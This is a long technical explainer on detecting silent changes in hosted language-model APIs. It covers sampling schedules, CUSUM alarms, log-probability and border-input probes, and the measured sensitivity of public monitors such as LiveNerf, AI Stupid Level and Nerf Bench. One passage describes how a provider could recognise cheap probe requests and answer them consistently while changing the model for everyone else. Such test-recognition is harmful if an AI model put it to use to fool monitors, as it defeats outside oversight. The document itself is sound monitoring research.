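Share trades happen at irregular times, so economists have studied how this timing affects their estimates. *The Effects of Random and Discrete Sampling when Estimating Continuous-Time Diffusions* (Aït-Sahalia and Mykland, 2003) separates the precision lost because prices are seen only at certain moments from the precision lost because the gaps between those moments vary.

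Aït-Sahalia and Mykland compared three ways of estimating the same model. The first used both the prices and the exact times. The second used only the prices but allowed for random gaps between observations. The third treated every gap as if it had the average length. They found that discarding the times lost at least as much precision as not seeing the price continuously, and often much more. The third method also produced biased estimates, and a longer record did not remove the bias. They later extended the analysis to a broader class of methods in *Estimators of diffusions with randomly spaced discrete observations* (2004).

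These results are about what economists lose by ignoring the sampling times, so they do not count against random sampling. The 2003 study also cites earlier work showing that random times can sometimes prevent aliasing. A tester can avoid the loss by recording when each run happened. The times matter for the local-level model, which allows for more movement over a longer gap. If behaviour stays constant between rare changes, the gaps affect only how long the tester waits, because the evidence in a score does not depend on the time since the previous run.

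The analysis does not show whether random or regular runs find a change in a model sooner. It assumes a continuously moving value that economists observe without noise, and it estimates the parameters of that movement instead of detecting a change.

### Runs triggered by releases and complaints

Checking release notes and model version numbers every day takes almost no effort. When a change is announced, the tester can run the panel immediately and compare its scores with those from before the change. This needs only an ordinary before-and-after test, with no allowance for an unknown start date.

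Spreading a triggered test over several days is still worthwhile because of run noise. Suppose a provider releases a new version, the tester knows the old baseline accurately, and run noise is independent from day to day. At a 5% false-alarm probability, a single run of 1,050 queries has a 64% chance of detecting a five-point fall, while three runs of 350 on successive days have an 84% chance. The tester can check the first run immediately for a large fall and use all three to check for a smaller one.

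User complaints can reveal faults that the panel does not cover. A run triggered by complaints should reproduce the conditions users describe and also include the regular panel, so that the tester can see whether the fault affects other uses.

However, complaints do not arrive at random times. If people complain more when the service is crowded, runs triggered by complaints will have more run noise than scheduled ones. Economists face the same problem when the time of a trade depends on the price they are measuring. In *Testing for Endogeneity of Irregular Sampling Schemes*, Kolokolov, Livieri and Pirino (2022) found that the times of trades in New York Stock Exchange data were strongly related to the noise in prices, but they found no such relationship with the underlying value.

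Suppose complaints tend to come when run noise is lowering scores by 2 points. If the model hasn't changed, a scheduled run of 1,000 queries adds −1.95 on average to the CUSUM evidence, which keeps the total near zero. A run triggered by complaints adds only −0.39, so a series of them could easily cause a false alarm. The tester should keep triggered runs out of the regular CUSUM and confirm any fall with further runs at times chosen in advance.

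Triggered runs cannot replace the schedule, because providers do not announce every change and users do not notice every fault.

### Choosing a schedule

The tester can work through the choices in this order:

1. Set the longest acceptable interval. It should be no longer than the shortest fault the schedule must catch, and half of it should be an acceptable average wait for noticing a very large fall.
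2. Reserve part of the budget for triggered runs, and convert the rest into queries per day. Express the fixed cost of a run as a number of queries, f.
3. Use the calibration runs to estimate the query variance, the run-noise variance and how long the run noise lasts.
4. Calculate the run size √(f × query variance / run-noise variance). If the run noise is too small to measure, use the largest run the budget allows at the interval from step 1.
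5. Divide the daily budget by the run size plus f to get the number of runs a day. If the runs are closer together than the run noise lasts, use fewer and larger ones, unless short faults require the higher cadence. If they are further apart than step 1 allows, make them smaller and more frequent.
6. Set the CUSUM threshold for the chosen false-alarm interval and calculate the delay for the smallest fall that matters. If it is too long, increase the budget, accept more false alarms or settle for detecting only larger falls.
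7. Spread the runs evenly over the day from a random starting time, or use a fixed hour with occasional extra runs at busy times. Record the exact time of every run.
8. Decide in advance which releases, version changes and complaints will trigger extra runs, and analyse those runs separately.

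## Frequent cheap probes backed by larger tests

Running a panel of scored questions several times a day soon becomes expensive. In 2025 Jacob Phillips's DailyBench tested five models four times a day on a version of HELM Lite, a general benchmark for language models. Chauvin and colleagues report that DailyBench stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. That is 25 cents for each test of one model, or about $1,800 a year for all five.

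A tester with a fixed budget can run a test twice as often if it costs half as much. Asking fewer questions makes panel scores noisier, so researchers have developed very short tests called probes. A probe only checks whether the model still chooses its words in the same way, which can take far fewer tokens than checking whether its answers are as good as before. A tester can run a probe often and use the panel only when something seems to have changed.

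### Log-probability tracking

Some APIs return the log-probabilities of the likeliest tokens at each position in an answer. A log-probability is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives a token. Chauvin and colleagues use these numbers as follows:

1. The tester sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token of output, with the log-probabilities of the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens.
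2. The tester repeats the request to collect one set of answers from before a possible change and one from after it.
3. For each token, the tester averages the log-probabilities in each set. If a token is missing from one answer's list, the tester fills in the lowest value on that list, because the true value cannot be higher.
4. The test statistic is the average, over all tokens, of the absolute difference between the two averages.
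5. The tester pools the answers, splits them at random into two new sets and recalculates the statistic, many times over. The p-value is the share of random splits that give a statistic at least as large as the real one.

The last step is a permutation test, which works whatever the distribution of the noise. The method needs so few answers because the random choice of a token does not affect the log-probabilities, although server nondeterminism still makes them fluctuate. Suppose an update raises one token's probability from 50% to 52%. A tester who sees only which token the model picks needs about 9,800 answers from each version to detect the change with 80% power. The same change raises the token's log-probability by 0.039. If server noise gives the log-probability a standard deviation of 0.03 (an illustrative figure), a tester who can see it needs about 9 answers from each version.

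Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to compare how well different methods detect small changes. It creates 58 altered versions of a model by training it further on 1 to 512 real conversations, deleting some of its weights or adding random noise to them. They used it on five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters to compare log-probability tracking with two alternatives. The first scores the model on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. The second is model equality testing, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed to check whether two APIs give the same distribution of answers. It counts the positions at which two answers differ, then checks whether answers from different APIs differ more than answers from the same one. Chauvin and colleagues ran this test with 25 prompts and 50-token answers.

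The table gives each method's area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a comparison with an altered model produces a larger statistic than a comparison of the original with itself. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The last column shows the smallest share of deleted weights that each method detected with an AUC of at least 0.9.

| Method | AUC | Yearly cost of hourly sampling | Smallest deletion detected |
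|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 | 0.1% or less |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 | 6% |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 | 50% |

The 95% confidence intervals for log-probability tracking (0.864 to 0.958) and the algebra questions (0.802 to 0.944) overlap, so the difference in price is much clearer than the difference in overall accuracy. All three methods performed poorly on LoRA, a common form of further training that adjusts the weights through a small add-on. In one model, one step of LoRA moved the weights about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary training.

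The yearly costs are for one answer per prompt every hour, but the AUCs come from comparing ten answers per prompt on each side. Collecting ten new answers per prompt at that rate takes ten hours. Collecting ten per prompt every hour would cost $1.40 a year for log-probabilities and about $3,300 for the algebra questions.

A high AUC also does not guarantee a useful hourly alarm. Suppose the test statistic follows a normal distribution, and a particular change shifts it enough to give an AUC of 0.9. With a threshold that allows one false alarm a year, a single hourly test would catch that change only 3% of the time. A CUSUM, which Chauvin and colleagues suggest trying, would catch it after about five hourly tests if each used new, independent answers.

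### Hourly sampling of 189 endpoints

In their field study, Chauvin and colleagues compared the latest 24 hourly answers from each endpoint with the previous 24. They flagged a change if the statistic was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its running mean over 100 samples. They found 37 suspected changes in 42.8 endpoint-years of tracking, affecting 29 endpoints at 7 of the 10 providers.

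This alarm is much less sensitive than the benchmark results suggest. A statistic of 1.0 means token probabilities typically changed by a factor of 2.7. A sudden change that moves log-probabilities by an average of 2 would reach the 1.0 limit after about 12 hours, when new answers fill half of the later window. A change that moves them by less than 1 would probably never reach it. If the 100-sample window includes the hours since the change, the rising statistic also raises its own threshold.

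Comparing neighbouring days cancels any daily cycle but makes gradual drift hard to detect. If a change is spread evenly over 30 days, the difference between neighbouring days is only a thirtieth of what it would be if the same change happened all at once.

The overall rate of 0.86 changes per endpoint-year has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6 to 1.2, assuming the changes were independent. Rates varied widely between providers. Fireworks had 9 suspected changes in 4.1 endpoint-years and OpenAI had none in 6.9, though a true rate of up to about 0.4 a year could plausibly have produced none. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models. A provider can change how it runs these models even though their weights are public, so they may be less stable than users expect.

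### Border inputs

Many APIs do not return log-probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) showed how to get similar sensitivity from the output tokens alone. The method uses border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely.

If two tokens have raw scores z₁ and z₂ and no other token is close, the software picks the first with probability

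p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z₁ − z₂)/T)),

where T is the temperature. Dividing by a small T magnifies any change in the gap between the scores. Suppose an update raises z₁ by 0.02. The table shows the effect when the tokens start out tied and when the first starts with a lead of 1.

| Temperature | p if tied, before and after | Queries a side to detect it | p with a lead of 1, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
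| 1 | 50% and 50.5% | about 157,000 | 73.1% and 73.5% |
| 0.1 | 50% and 55% | about 1,600 | 99.995% and 99.996% |
| 0.01 | 50% and 88% | about 20 | 100% and 100% |

For a small change, the information in each query is approximately

p(1 − p) × (change in gap / T)².

With a tie, p(1 − p) stays at a quarter, so the information grows without limit as T approaches zero. Without a tie, p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially, much faster than 1/T² grows, so the information approaches zero. Chauvin and colleagues prove a version of this result for any number of tokens.

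To find border inputs, the tester sends many short random prompts three times each at the lowest available temperature and keeps those that produce more than one first token. If two tokens are equally likely, both will appear within three answers 75% of the time. Finding a border input took fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the commercial endpoints.

Exact ties between tokens should almost never occur in theory. Chauvin and colleagues attribute the ones they found to rounding and to server nondeterminism, which can change which token is chosen in a near-tie. The noise that makes scores harder to compare therefore helps this method work. It may also cause false alarms, because a change in server load could alter how often each token is chosen.

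For monitoring, the researchers chose five border inputs, with 50 reference answers and three new answers to each. They measured how far the new token frequencies were from the reference frequencies and averaged this distance over the prompts. Raising an alarm whenever an expected token failed to appear would have given a false alarm in 76% of tests, because each test has five prompts and an unchanged model gives three identical answers to an even two-way tie a quarter of the time. On an extended version of TinyChange, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year for hourly tests. At the same cost, the best alternative that also used only the text of the answers reached 0.61.

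That $2.20 pays for 15 requests an hour, while the $0.14 for log-probability tracking pays for one, so the two methods cost about the same per request.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 commercial endpoints once a day for 23 days and detected changes in 8. They counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four, so short faults did not count. Together AI's public changelog directly confirms one of the eight changes. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model with twice as many parameters.

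Eight changes in 23 days is about 2.4 per endpoint-year, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 5. The log-probability study found 0.86, but the two studies used different endpoints and thresholds, so the higher rate is not evidence that changes have become more frequent. The model behind a name that a provider openly redirects can change even more often. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) counts ten documented releases in nineteen months behind DeepSeek's API name "deepseek-chat", about one every two months.

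### Probes for current closed models

Both methods depend on access that many providers restrict. In 2025 Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, returned log-probabilities. In an OpenAI developer forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", which are models that write out intermediate steps before answering. In other tests in the thread, GPT-5.1 returned log-probabilities, but requests to GPT-5.2 for more than one candidate token produced server errors.

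Border inputs require a low temperature and a visible first token. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out the temperature setting, and some values return an error. Because the models always think before answering, a request with a small token limit can run out of tokens before any visible text appears. According to Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*, users cannot turn off thinking in that model either, and the API hides the thinking text by default.

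Some restrictions produce no error. For example, OpenRouter ignores the temperature setting for Claude 4.7 Opus, so a tester who set it to zero would get answers at the default temperature. The tester would then mistake many ordinary prompts for border inputs because their answers varied.

Other probes use only ordinary text answers. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model to choose from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colours. Different models tend to pick different options. The tester asks five such questions 50 times each, compares the answer frequencies with stored ones using a chi-squared test for each question, and combines the five p-values into one.

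They tested 16 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, by substituting each for every other. In a closer study of four of the models, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time. An audit of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048, after an initial $0.06 to $0.96 for the reference set. But replacing a whole model is a much larger change than most updates, and they did not test the method on changes as small as those in TinyChange.

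An audit of GPT-6 Sol costs 3.5 cents. Hourly audits would cost about $307 a year, nearly as much as the algebra questions in the earlier comparison, while daily audits would cost about $13. Daily testing would require a stricter threshold than the paper's 5%.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, which sends a model 800 short requests every few hours. It converts each answer into a vector and measures whether answers from different times are further apart than answers from the same time. It then accumulates the evidence over successive comparisons with a baseline. In hourly tests on a model that Leshin and colleagues hosted themselves, it detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and lower numerical precision at the next run. A small change in temperature, from 0.7 to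 0.6, took 18 runs to detect. They observed no false alarms around these changes, but the tests were too short to measure how often false alarms occur.

Their prompts stay the same for every model, but a tester using border inputs may have to search for new ones after each change. Chauvin and colleagues found that border inputs for one model are no more likely than chance to work on another.

### Triggering a behavioural test

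A probe alarm is a reason to run a larger test. Chauvin and colleagues recommend log-probability tracking for this purpose, as a cheap first check that leads to deeper investigation. A tester can arrange the two stages like this:

1. Collect a baseline for the probe and a separate baseline for the frozen panel while no change is known.
2. Run the probe hourly or daily, and repeat it immediately after an alarm.
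3. If the repeat agrees, run the panel straight away and again on the next two days, and compare the scores with the panel's baseline.
4. Record the result, then give the probe a new baseline so that it can detect the next change.
5. Continue to run the panel at longer intervals even when the probe raises no alarm.

Unlike the probe, the panel should keep its original baseline after a small change, so that successive small losses add up to a visible one.

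Using a cheap daily probe to decide when to run extra panel tests can save a lot of money. Suppose a panel test uses 1,050 queries at 2 cents each, or $21. Running it weekly costs about $1,090 a year. Now suppose a daily probe costs $13 a year and each alarm triggers a panel test. If the probe averages four false alarms and 0.86 correct detections a year, the triggered tests cost about $102. Monthly panel tests add $252, for a total of about $370 a year.

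The second stage also filters out most of the probe's false alarms. If an unchanged panel score has a 5% chance of appearing to change, about five triggered tests a year produce one false result roughly every four years. This calculation assumes the noise in the two stages is independent. A crowded server could disturb the probe and lower the panel score on the same day, which is another reason to spread the panel over three days. The monthly tests need their own CUSUM threshold and add false alarms of their own.

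The tester can therefore accept more false alarms from a probe than from a panel. Setting the probe's threshold too high is riskier than setting it too low, because both the probe and the panel must detect a change. If the probe detects 90% of changes and the panel detects 84% of those, together they detect 76%. The monthly tests give the tester another chance to find the rest.

### Changes that a probe can misjudge or miss

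A probe shows that something changed, but not whether it matters to users. One of the 37 suspected changes in the log-probability study affected only how the API displayed the tokens, not their probabilities. The cause was probably a superficial change to the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Leshin and colleagues flagged a change at the provider Parasail in December 2025, and Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. Neither study measured whether answer quality changed.

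A larger shift in the probe's results does not necessarily mean a more serious change in the model. New hardware could move many log-probabilities slightly, while a narrow LoRA update could barely affect the answer to "x" but change how the model responds to medical questions. Some endpoints also vary too much for a sensitive probe to be useful. In November 2025, almost every run of Stability Monitor on one model hosted by DeepInfra raised an alarm, while runs on the same model hosted by its developer, Moonshot, raised none. Running a panel after every alarm at DeepInfra would have saved nothing over running one after every probe.

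Other changes don't affect the probe's requests at all. The 2026 Claude Code faults, for example, occurred only in that product and, in one case, only in sessions that had been idle. A one-token request would also miss a new safety filter that acts only on certain topics, or a setting that makes answers end sooner without changing how they begin.

Averaging the answers to probes dilutes faults that affect few requests, as it does with panels. During the 24 days when the 2025 routing error affected about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests, an hourly probe would have sent about five of its 576 requests to the wrong servers. Five unusual answers spread over 24 days would barely move the average of a 24-hour window. If the API had returned log-probabilities, a tester could have looked for single answers far outside the usual range as well as shifts in the average.

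An hourly request for one token in reply to "x" is also easy to recognise. Chauvin and colleagues point out that a provider could answer such requests consistently while changing the model for everyone else. They think this would be risky, because other tests could expose the inconsistency, which would damage the provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. Miao and colleagues consider the same tactic by companies that resell access to models. Panel questions that resemble ordinary use are harder to single out, which is another reason to keep running the panel on a schedule.

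Providers can also limit access without warning. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, though not through its own API. Contracts can restrict testing as well. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine providers had terms that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly be read that way.

### Checking probes against known changes

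Testers rarely learn whether a suspected change was real. According to Abraham and Bucknall, eight of nine providers publish release notes, but only three or four (the paper gives both numbers) document changes in the behaviour of existing versions. They found no provider that lets an outsider verify that the model behind an API is the one evaluated in the provider's published safety evaluation.

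There are too few confirmed cases to calculate what share of real changes a probe detects or what share of its alarms are false. The rates of 0.86 and 2.4 changes per endpoint-year could be too high if noise caused some alarms, or too low because neither study counted small changes.

Testers can partly measure how well a probe detects changes by using changes whose dates they already know. When a provider announces that it has redirected a name such as "chat-latest", the probe should raise an alarm soon afterwards. If it does not, the tester should not rely on it to detect unannounced changes of a similar size. To measure false alarms, the tester needs a model that stays the same. The hosting company Replicate identifies each deployed version by a hash, a code calculated from its contents, and keeps old versions available. A tester can run the probe on one of these versions for several months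 and count the alarms, although some could still come from hardware changes.

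## Checking whether an existing schedule could have seen a change

A tester can check a whole monitoring schedule against known changes, in much the same way as a probe. When a monitor finds no change, the model may have been stable, or the monitor may have been too noisy, too slow or aimed at the wrong behaviour. To find out which, the tester can:

1. calculate the minimum detectable effect from the noise in actual runs
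2. make known changes on purpose and see whether the alarm goes off
3. replay past incidents and work out which ones the schedule would have caught
4. report "no change found" together with the changes the schedule would have missed.

The standard error used to calculate the minimum detectable effect should be estimated from data. Arnob (2026), in *LLM regression testing*, ran one model ten times on the same 150 maths problems with nothing changed. The scores ranged from 81.3% to 86.0%, and 22% of the pairs of runs differed by three points or more. A paired test, which compares the runs question by question, flagged none of them. The ten scores have a standard deviation of 1.7 points, whereas the binomial formula gives 3.0 because it ignores differences in difficulty between problems. With a 5% false-alarm probability and 80% power, the smallest change detectable by comparing two single runs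 of this test is therefore between six and seven points.

For designs too complicated for a formula, teaching slides from Princeton University recommend simulation.

### LiveNerf's ten-day windows

LiveNerf is an open-source project that checks whether models get worse after release. *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found* (NinjaHawk, 2026) describes the project's first month. LiveNerf began testing Claude Opus 5.5 daily on 24 September 2026, about two and a half days after the model's launch.

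NinjaHawk chose the questions by putting 2,336 science, general-knowledge and mathematics questions to the model four times each. The model got about 97% of them right every time or wrong every time, which makes them nearly useless for detecting small changes. The frozen panel is 78 questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes missed. Choosing them took 9,344 queries, about the same number as 120 daily runs of the panel. LiveNerf also asks 12 control questions each day, and sends all its questions through a fixed version of Claude Code with fixed settings.

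| Window | Accuracy | Change from baseline ± standard error | Median output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1–10 (baseline) | 58.4% | | 588 |
| Days 11–20 | 59.2% | +0.7 ± 1.8 points | 606 |
| Days 21–30 | 57.1% | −1.5 ± 1.8 points | 594 |

Neither window met the threshold NinjaHawk set in advance. Each window contains 780 answers, so the binomial formula would give a standard error of 2.5 points for the difference. The reported standard error is only 1.8 points because the panel is frozen, which here reduces the error about as much as doubling the number of queries would. The same noise level implies a standard error of about 4 points for a single day's score, so the "noticeable day-to-day swings" in the results are to be expected.

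NinjaHawk gives the minimum detectable effect as about 6.6 points per window. With a standard error of 1.8 points and the 99% confidence threshold used in the project's validation tests, a test would detect a change of that size about 86% of the time, but a three-point fall only 18% of the time.

Reliably detecting a three-point fall would take (6.6/3)², or about 4.8, times as many queries in both the baseline and the later windows, which is about 380 a day instead of 78. Adding queries only to the later windows would not be enough, because the baseline's standard error of about 1.3 points would keep the minimum detectable effect at about 4.7 points or higher, however many queries the later windows contained.

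Keeping 78 queries a day would mean lengthening the baseline and comparison windows to 48 days each, or 96 days in total. Few models stay in heavy use that long. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports data from the hosting company Vercel that give AI models a half-life of six weeks.

Ten-day windows also dilute short faults. A four-day fault that falls entirely within one window moves that window's average by only 40% of its size, so it has to lower the score by 16.5 points to move the average by 6.6. If it straddles two windows, with two days in each, it has to lower the score by 33 points. Comparing only the four affected days with the baseline would reduce the required drop to about 9 points, but the tester would have to know the dates.

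The window rule usually detects a lasting 6.6-point fall 10 to 20 days after it starts, at the end of the first full window that follows the start. A pair of CUSUM totals, which don't use fixed windows, would detect the fall in about five days at the same false-alarm rate if the baseline were exact and the daily noise independent. The ten-day baseline is not exact, so the real advantage would be smaller.

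### What the screened panel measures

Screening makes the panel very sensitive to changes that affect borderline questions. The panel's 78 questions are 3.3% of the original pool, so if only their results changed, a 6.6-point fall on the panel would correspond to a 0.2-point fall on the whole pool.

The panel has no such advantage with faults that affect answers at random. If a server error ruined 5% of all answers, the panel score would fall by only 2.9 points, because the model already misses over 40% of these questions. The score on a panel of questions that the model always gets right would fall by 5 points and have almost no query noise. The tester could use difficult questions to detect small losses of ability and easy ones to detect broken answers.

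Screening also tends to select faulty questions, because a question with a wrong answer key can easily look like one the model sometimes gets right. NinjaHawk reviewed 80 items, including two later excluded, and found eight answer keys that looked wrong and around 30 ambiguous questions. If a loss of ability raised the score on those eight items by as much as it lowered the score on the others, a real five-point fall would appear as four points, and detecting it would take over 50% more queries.

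NinjaHawk kept the panel frozen but documented the problems and analysed their effect separately. This was sensible, because removing questions after seeing the results could create or hide a change. Auditing the keys before the baseline began would have been better.

### Making known changes on purpose

A deliberate change tests the whole system, including the questions, grading and alarm. Outside testers can lower a closed model's reasoning effort, edit its system prompt or substitute another model, but they cannot alter its weights. With an open-weight model they can also try quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision. *When LLMs get significantly worse* proposes a hypothesis test for deciding whether such an optimisation has lowered accuracy or the difference is noise.

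LiveNerf tried three deliberate changes:

| Change | Accuracy | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Medium instead of high effort | −4.2 ± 3.9 points | −26% |
| Low instead of high effort | −8.3 ± 4.5 points | −62% |
| Opus 5 instead of Opus 5.5 | −3.8 ± 6.3 points | about −23% |

If the ± figures are standard errors, as in the window results, none of the three changes in accuracy is significant even at the 5% level. The low-effort result comes closest, at 1.8 standard errors. The model-swap data are consistent with anything from a fall of 16 points to a rise of 8, and NinjaHawk acknowledges that the test could not reliably distinguish the two models by accuracy.

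These tests used less data than the ten-day windows, so they understate what the daily schedule can detect. If the true loss from low effort is 8.3 points, a full window would detect it about 98% of the time. It would detect a true loss of 4.2 points about 40% of the time. A better validation would run the altered model until the standard error of its score matched that of a real window, which would take about six times as many answers as the low-effort test used.

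Output length was a much clearer signal. The median varied by only about 3% in the ordinary windows, while the deliberate changes reduced token use by 23% to 62%. NinjaHawk suggests that token counts might reveal an unannounced reduction in effort before accuracy does. They cost nothing extra to record, and a tester can run a separate CUSUM on them.

A change in answer length does not show whether quality has changed. The swap to Opus 5 and the reduction to medium effort shortened answers by similar amounts, so token count alone was not enough to distinguish them. An update could also make a model more concise without making it worse.

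### Replaying past incidents

The Claude Code faults of March and April 2026 are a useful test for LiveNerf because it uses the same product. One fault was a length limit that lasted four days and was linked to a 3% drop. If that means three percentage points, and all four days fell in one window, the window's average would fall by 1.2 points. LiveNerf would have about a 3% chance of detecting this, only slightly above its 1% chance of a false alarm.

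A monitor that stays on one version of Claude Code would probably not have encountered the fault, because it does not receive changes shipped in other versions. Anthropic delivered the fixes for the clearing bug and the length limit in new versions. Keeping the version constant helps to separate changes in the model from changes in the product, but it leaves out some of the changes that users complain about. To cover both, a tester could also run the panel through the latest version, though single questions would still miss the clearing bug.

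A tester can also insert artificial faults into stored results. For example, to simulate a five-point fall on LiveNerf's panel, the tester would pick a random start date, mark 8.6% of the correct answers after it as wrong, and apply the alarm rule. Repeating this a few thousand times with different dates gives the detection rate and the delay. Using real records preserves any run noise and daily cycles that a simple simulation would leave out. Applying the rule to the unaltered records, or to shuffled copies, gives a rough false-alarm rate.

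Replays can also test other safeguards. Anthropic ran its automated code reviewer on the changes that had introduced the clearing bug. When given all the relevant code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. This was a single case already known to contain a bug, so it doesn't show how many false warnings the tool would give on ordinary changes.

### AI Stupid Level's measured sensitivity

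AI Stupid Level, a public website that re-tests about 25 models, publishes unusually full figures on its own alarms. According to its *How we test AI models and detect drift*, every four hours the site runs seven coding tasks seven times each, and every day it runs four long reasoning sessions and nine tool-use tasks.

Each of the three suites has a Page-Hinkley detector, a relative of CUSUM. Every day it adds

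running mean of past scores − today's score − 0.01,

with scores on a scale from 0 to 1. It raises an alarm when the total is more than 0.30 above its lowest point. A five-point fall adds about 0.04 a day, so it takes about 7.5 days to reach the threshold. A two-point fall adds only 0.01 a day, and the running mean follows the scores down before the total gets that far.

To measure the detector's performance, AI Stupid Level inserted lasting falls into simulated scores, with 400 repetitions of each combination. These are some of the results, with the share detected within 30 days and the median delay:

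| Day-to-day noise (standard deviation) | 3-point fall | 5-point fall | 10-point fall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | 91%, 18 days | 100%, 8 days | 100%, 3 days | none in 44,000 days |
| 3 points | 88%, 15 days | 100%, 7 days | 100%, 3 days | one in about 4,400 days |
| 5 points | 84%, 11 days | 98%, 5 days | 99%, 2 days | one in about 180 days |

Noisier scores trigger alarms sooner here because the threshold is fixed, and noise can push the total over it even when the model hasn't changed. Adjusting the threshold to each model's noise would speed up detection for the steadier models. With 1.5 points of noise, a CUSUM with an exact baseline and one false alarm in 4,400 days would detect a three-point fall in about four days, compared with 18 for the Page-Hinkley detector. With 3 points of noise, it would take about 13 days, only slightly faster than the Page-Hinkley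 detector's 15.

Across 75 detectors, one false alarm per detector every 4,400 days also adds up to about one every two months. *WHEN DRIFT DETECTORS CRY WOLF* warns that researchers who evaluate detectors on artificial changes often overlook this accumulation. AI Stupid Level allows for it in its noisiest suite, tool use, by requiring the total to stay above a threshold of 0.50 for three daily runs. This stricter rule reduces false alarms across all models from about two a month to one every three or four months. It still catches 96% of five-point falls within 30 days, with a median delay of 15 days, but it catches fewer than half of three-point falls.

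Because the detectors compare scores with a running mean, they can miss a fall soon after a restart. They restart whenever the tests change, and need ten days of results before they can raise an alarm. If a model loses three points on the eleventh day, the lower scores soon pull the mean down. Without noise, the detector's total would peak at less than half the threshold, so the fall would never raise an alarm. With 50 days of earlier results, the same fall would raise one after about 20 days. A fixed baseline would avoid this problem.

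Taking the median of seven attempts at each coding task can also hide changes. Suppose a model's pass rate on a task falls from 90% to 80%. The chance that at least four of seven attempts pass falls only from 99.7% to 96.7%, so a ten-point loss shrinks to three points. For a task that the model passes about half the time, the median magnifies the loss instead.

An hourly "canary" checks for sudden collapses using two short tasks, each attempted twice. It compares the last 6 and 24 hours with the previous week, and raises an alarm if the score has fallen by at least 12 points and the fall is significant at the 1% level. AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection & LLM degradation monitoring* reports a replay in which the canary caught an artificial fall from 100 to 50 in all 22 cases, after a median of four hours. The replay shows that the canary can detect a collapse, but a 50-point fall is far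 above the 12-point threshold. A real fall of exactly 12 points would meet the size condition only about half the time at any one check.

An earlier version of the canary raised an alarm whenever a 24-hour average fell by 10%, without a significance test, and cut answers off at 500 tokens. AI Stupid Level has retracted all 446 incidents that this version produced. Auditing it with unchanged models before launch would probably have exposed the problem.

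### Nerf Bench's two-reading rule

Nerf Bench, another public monitor, reports a change only after two consecutive scores fall outside 90% to 110% of a model's baseline. If the baseline is 60%, that range is 54% to 66%.

If readings are independent and each falls outside the band with probability p, the average wait for two such readings in a row is (1 + p)/p² readings. The table applies this formula to a model with a true rate of 60%, assuming an exact baseline and binomial noise. The run sizes are illustrative.

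| Questions per reading | Readings between false alarms | Readings to detect a 5-point fall | Readings to detect a 10-point fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 8 | 3 |
| 400 | about 5,000 | 11 | 2 |
| 1,000 | tens of millions | 18 | 2 |

With 100 questions a day, the rule would give a false alarm about every 25 days, or every 46 days if both readings had to be on the same side of the band. Larger runs almost eliminate false alarms but make a five-point fall harder to detect, because 55% is inside the band and with less noise the readings stay there. The rule therefore allows changes of up to 10%, which is reasonable if smaller changes don't matter to users.

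Because the rule requires two readings, it can never report a fault that affects only one. With weekly readings, a four-day fault would go unreported however severe it was.

Calculating the rule's actual false-alarm rate requires not only the band but also the time between readings, the number of questions in each, the error in the baseline, and a series of scores from an unchanged model. The series would show how much scores vary and whether low scores tend to cluster. Persistent run noise would make false alarms much more common than the table suggests.

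### Reporting that nothing changed

A report of no change is more useful if it also gives the range of plausible changes. In LiveNerf's second comparison window, the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy runs from a fall of 5 points to a rise of 2. A full statement of the result would be that accuracy on this panel probably did not fall by more than 5 points on average between days 21 and 30, but that the test could have missed smaller losses, faults lasting a few days and changes in newer versions of Claude Code. NinjaHawk draws a similarly narrow conclusion, noting that the panel does not cover coding agents or long conversations.

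On 13 November 2026, AI Stupid Level's *Claude Opus 5* reported "no sustained decline" in any suite, with a combined score of 94 ± 2.3 and 50 to 52 days of history for the detectors. The length of the history is helpful, but the ± figure is the uncertainty of the current score, not the smallest decline the detectors could find. The detectors miss lasting falls of about two points or less, a limit that readers can find only in the methodology.

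### How the monitors compare

The table includes three systems from earlier sections. The GardenBench figure is an estimate for comparing the scores from two single days, each with 3 points of noise.

| Monitor | Cadence | Run size per model | Alarm rule | Known sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveNerf | Daily | 78 questions and 12 controls | Ten-day average against baseline | 6.6 points per window |
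| AI Stupid Level, coding | Every 4 hours | 7 tasks, 7 attempts each | Page-Hinkley on daily medians | 5 points in 5–8 days in simulations |
| AI Stupid Level, reasoning | Daily | 4 long sessions | Page-Hinkley | 5 points in 5–8 days in simulations |
| AI Stupid Level, tool use | Daily | 9 tasks | Page-Hinkley with a stricter threshold | 5 points in about 15 days |
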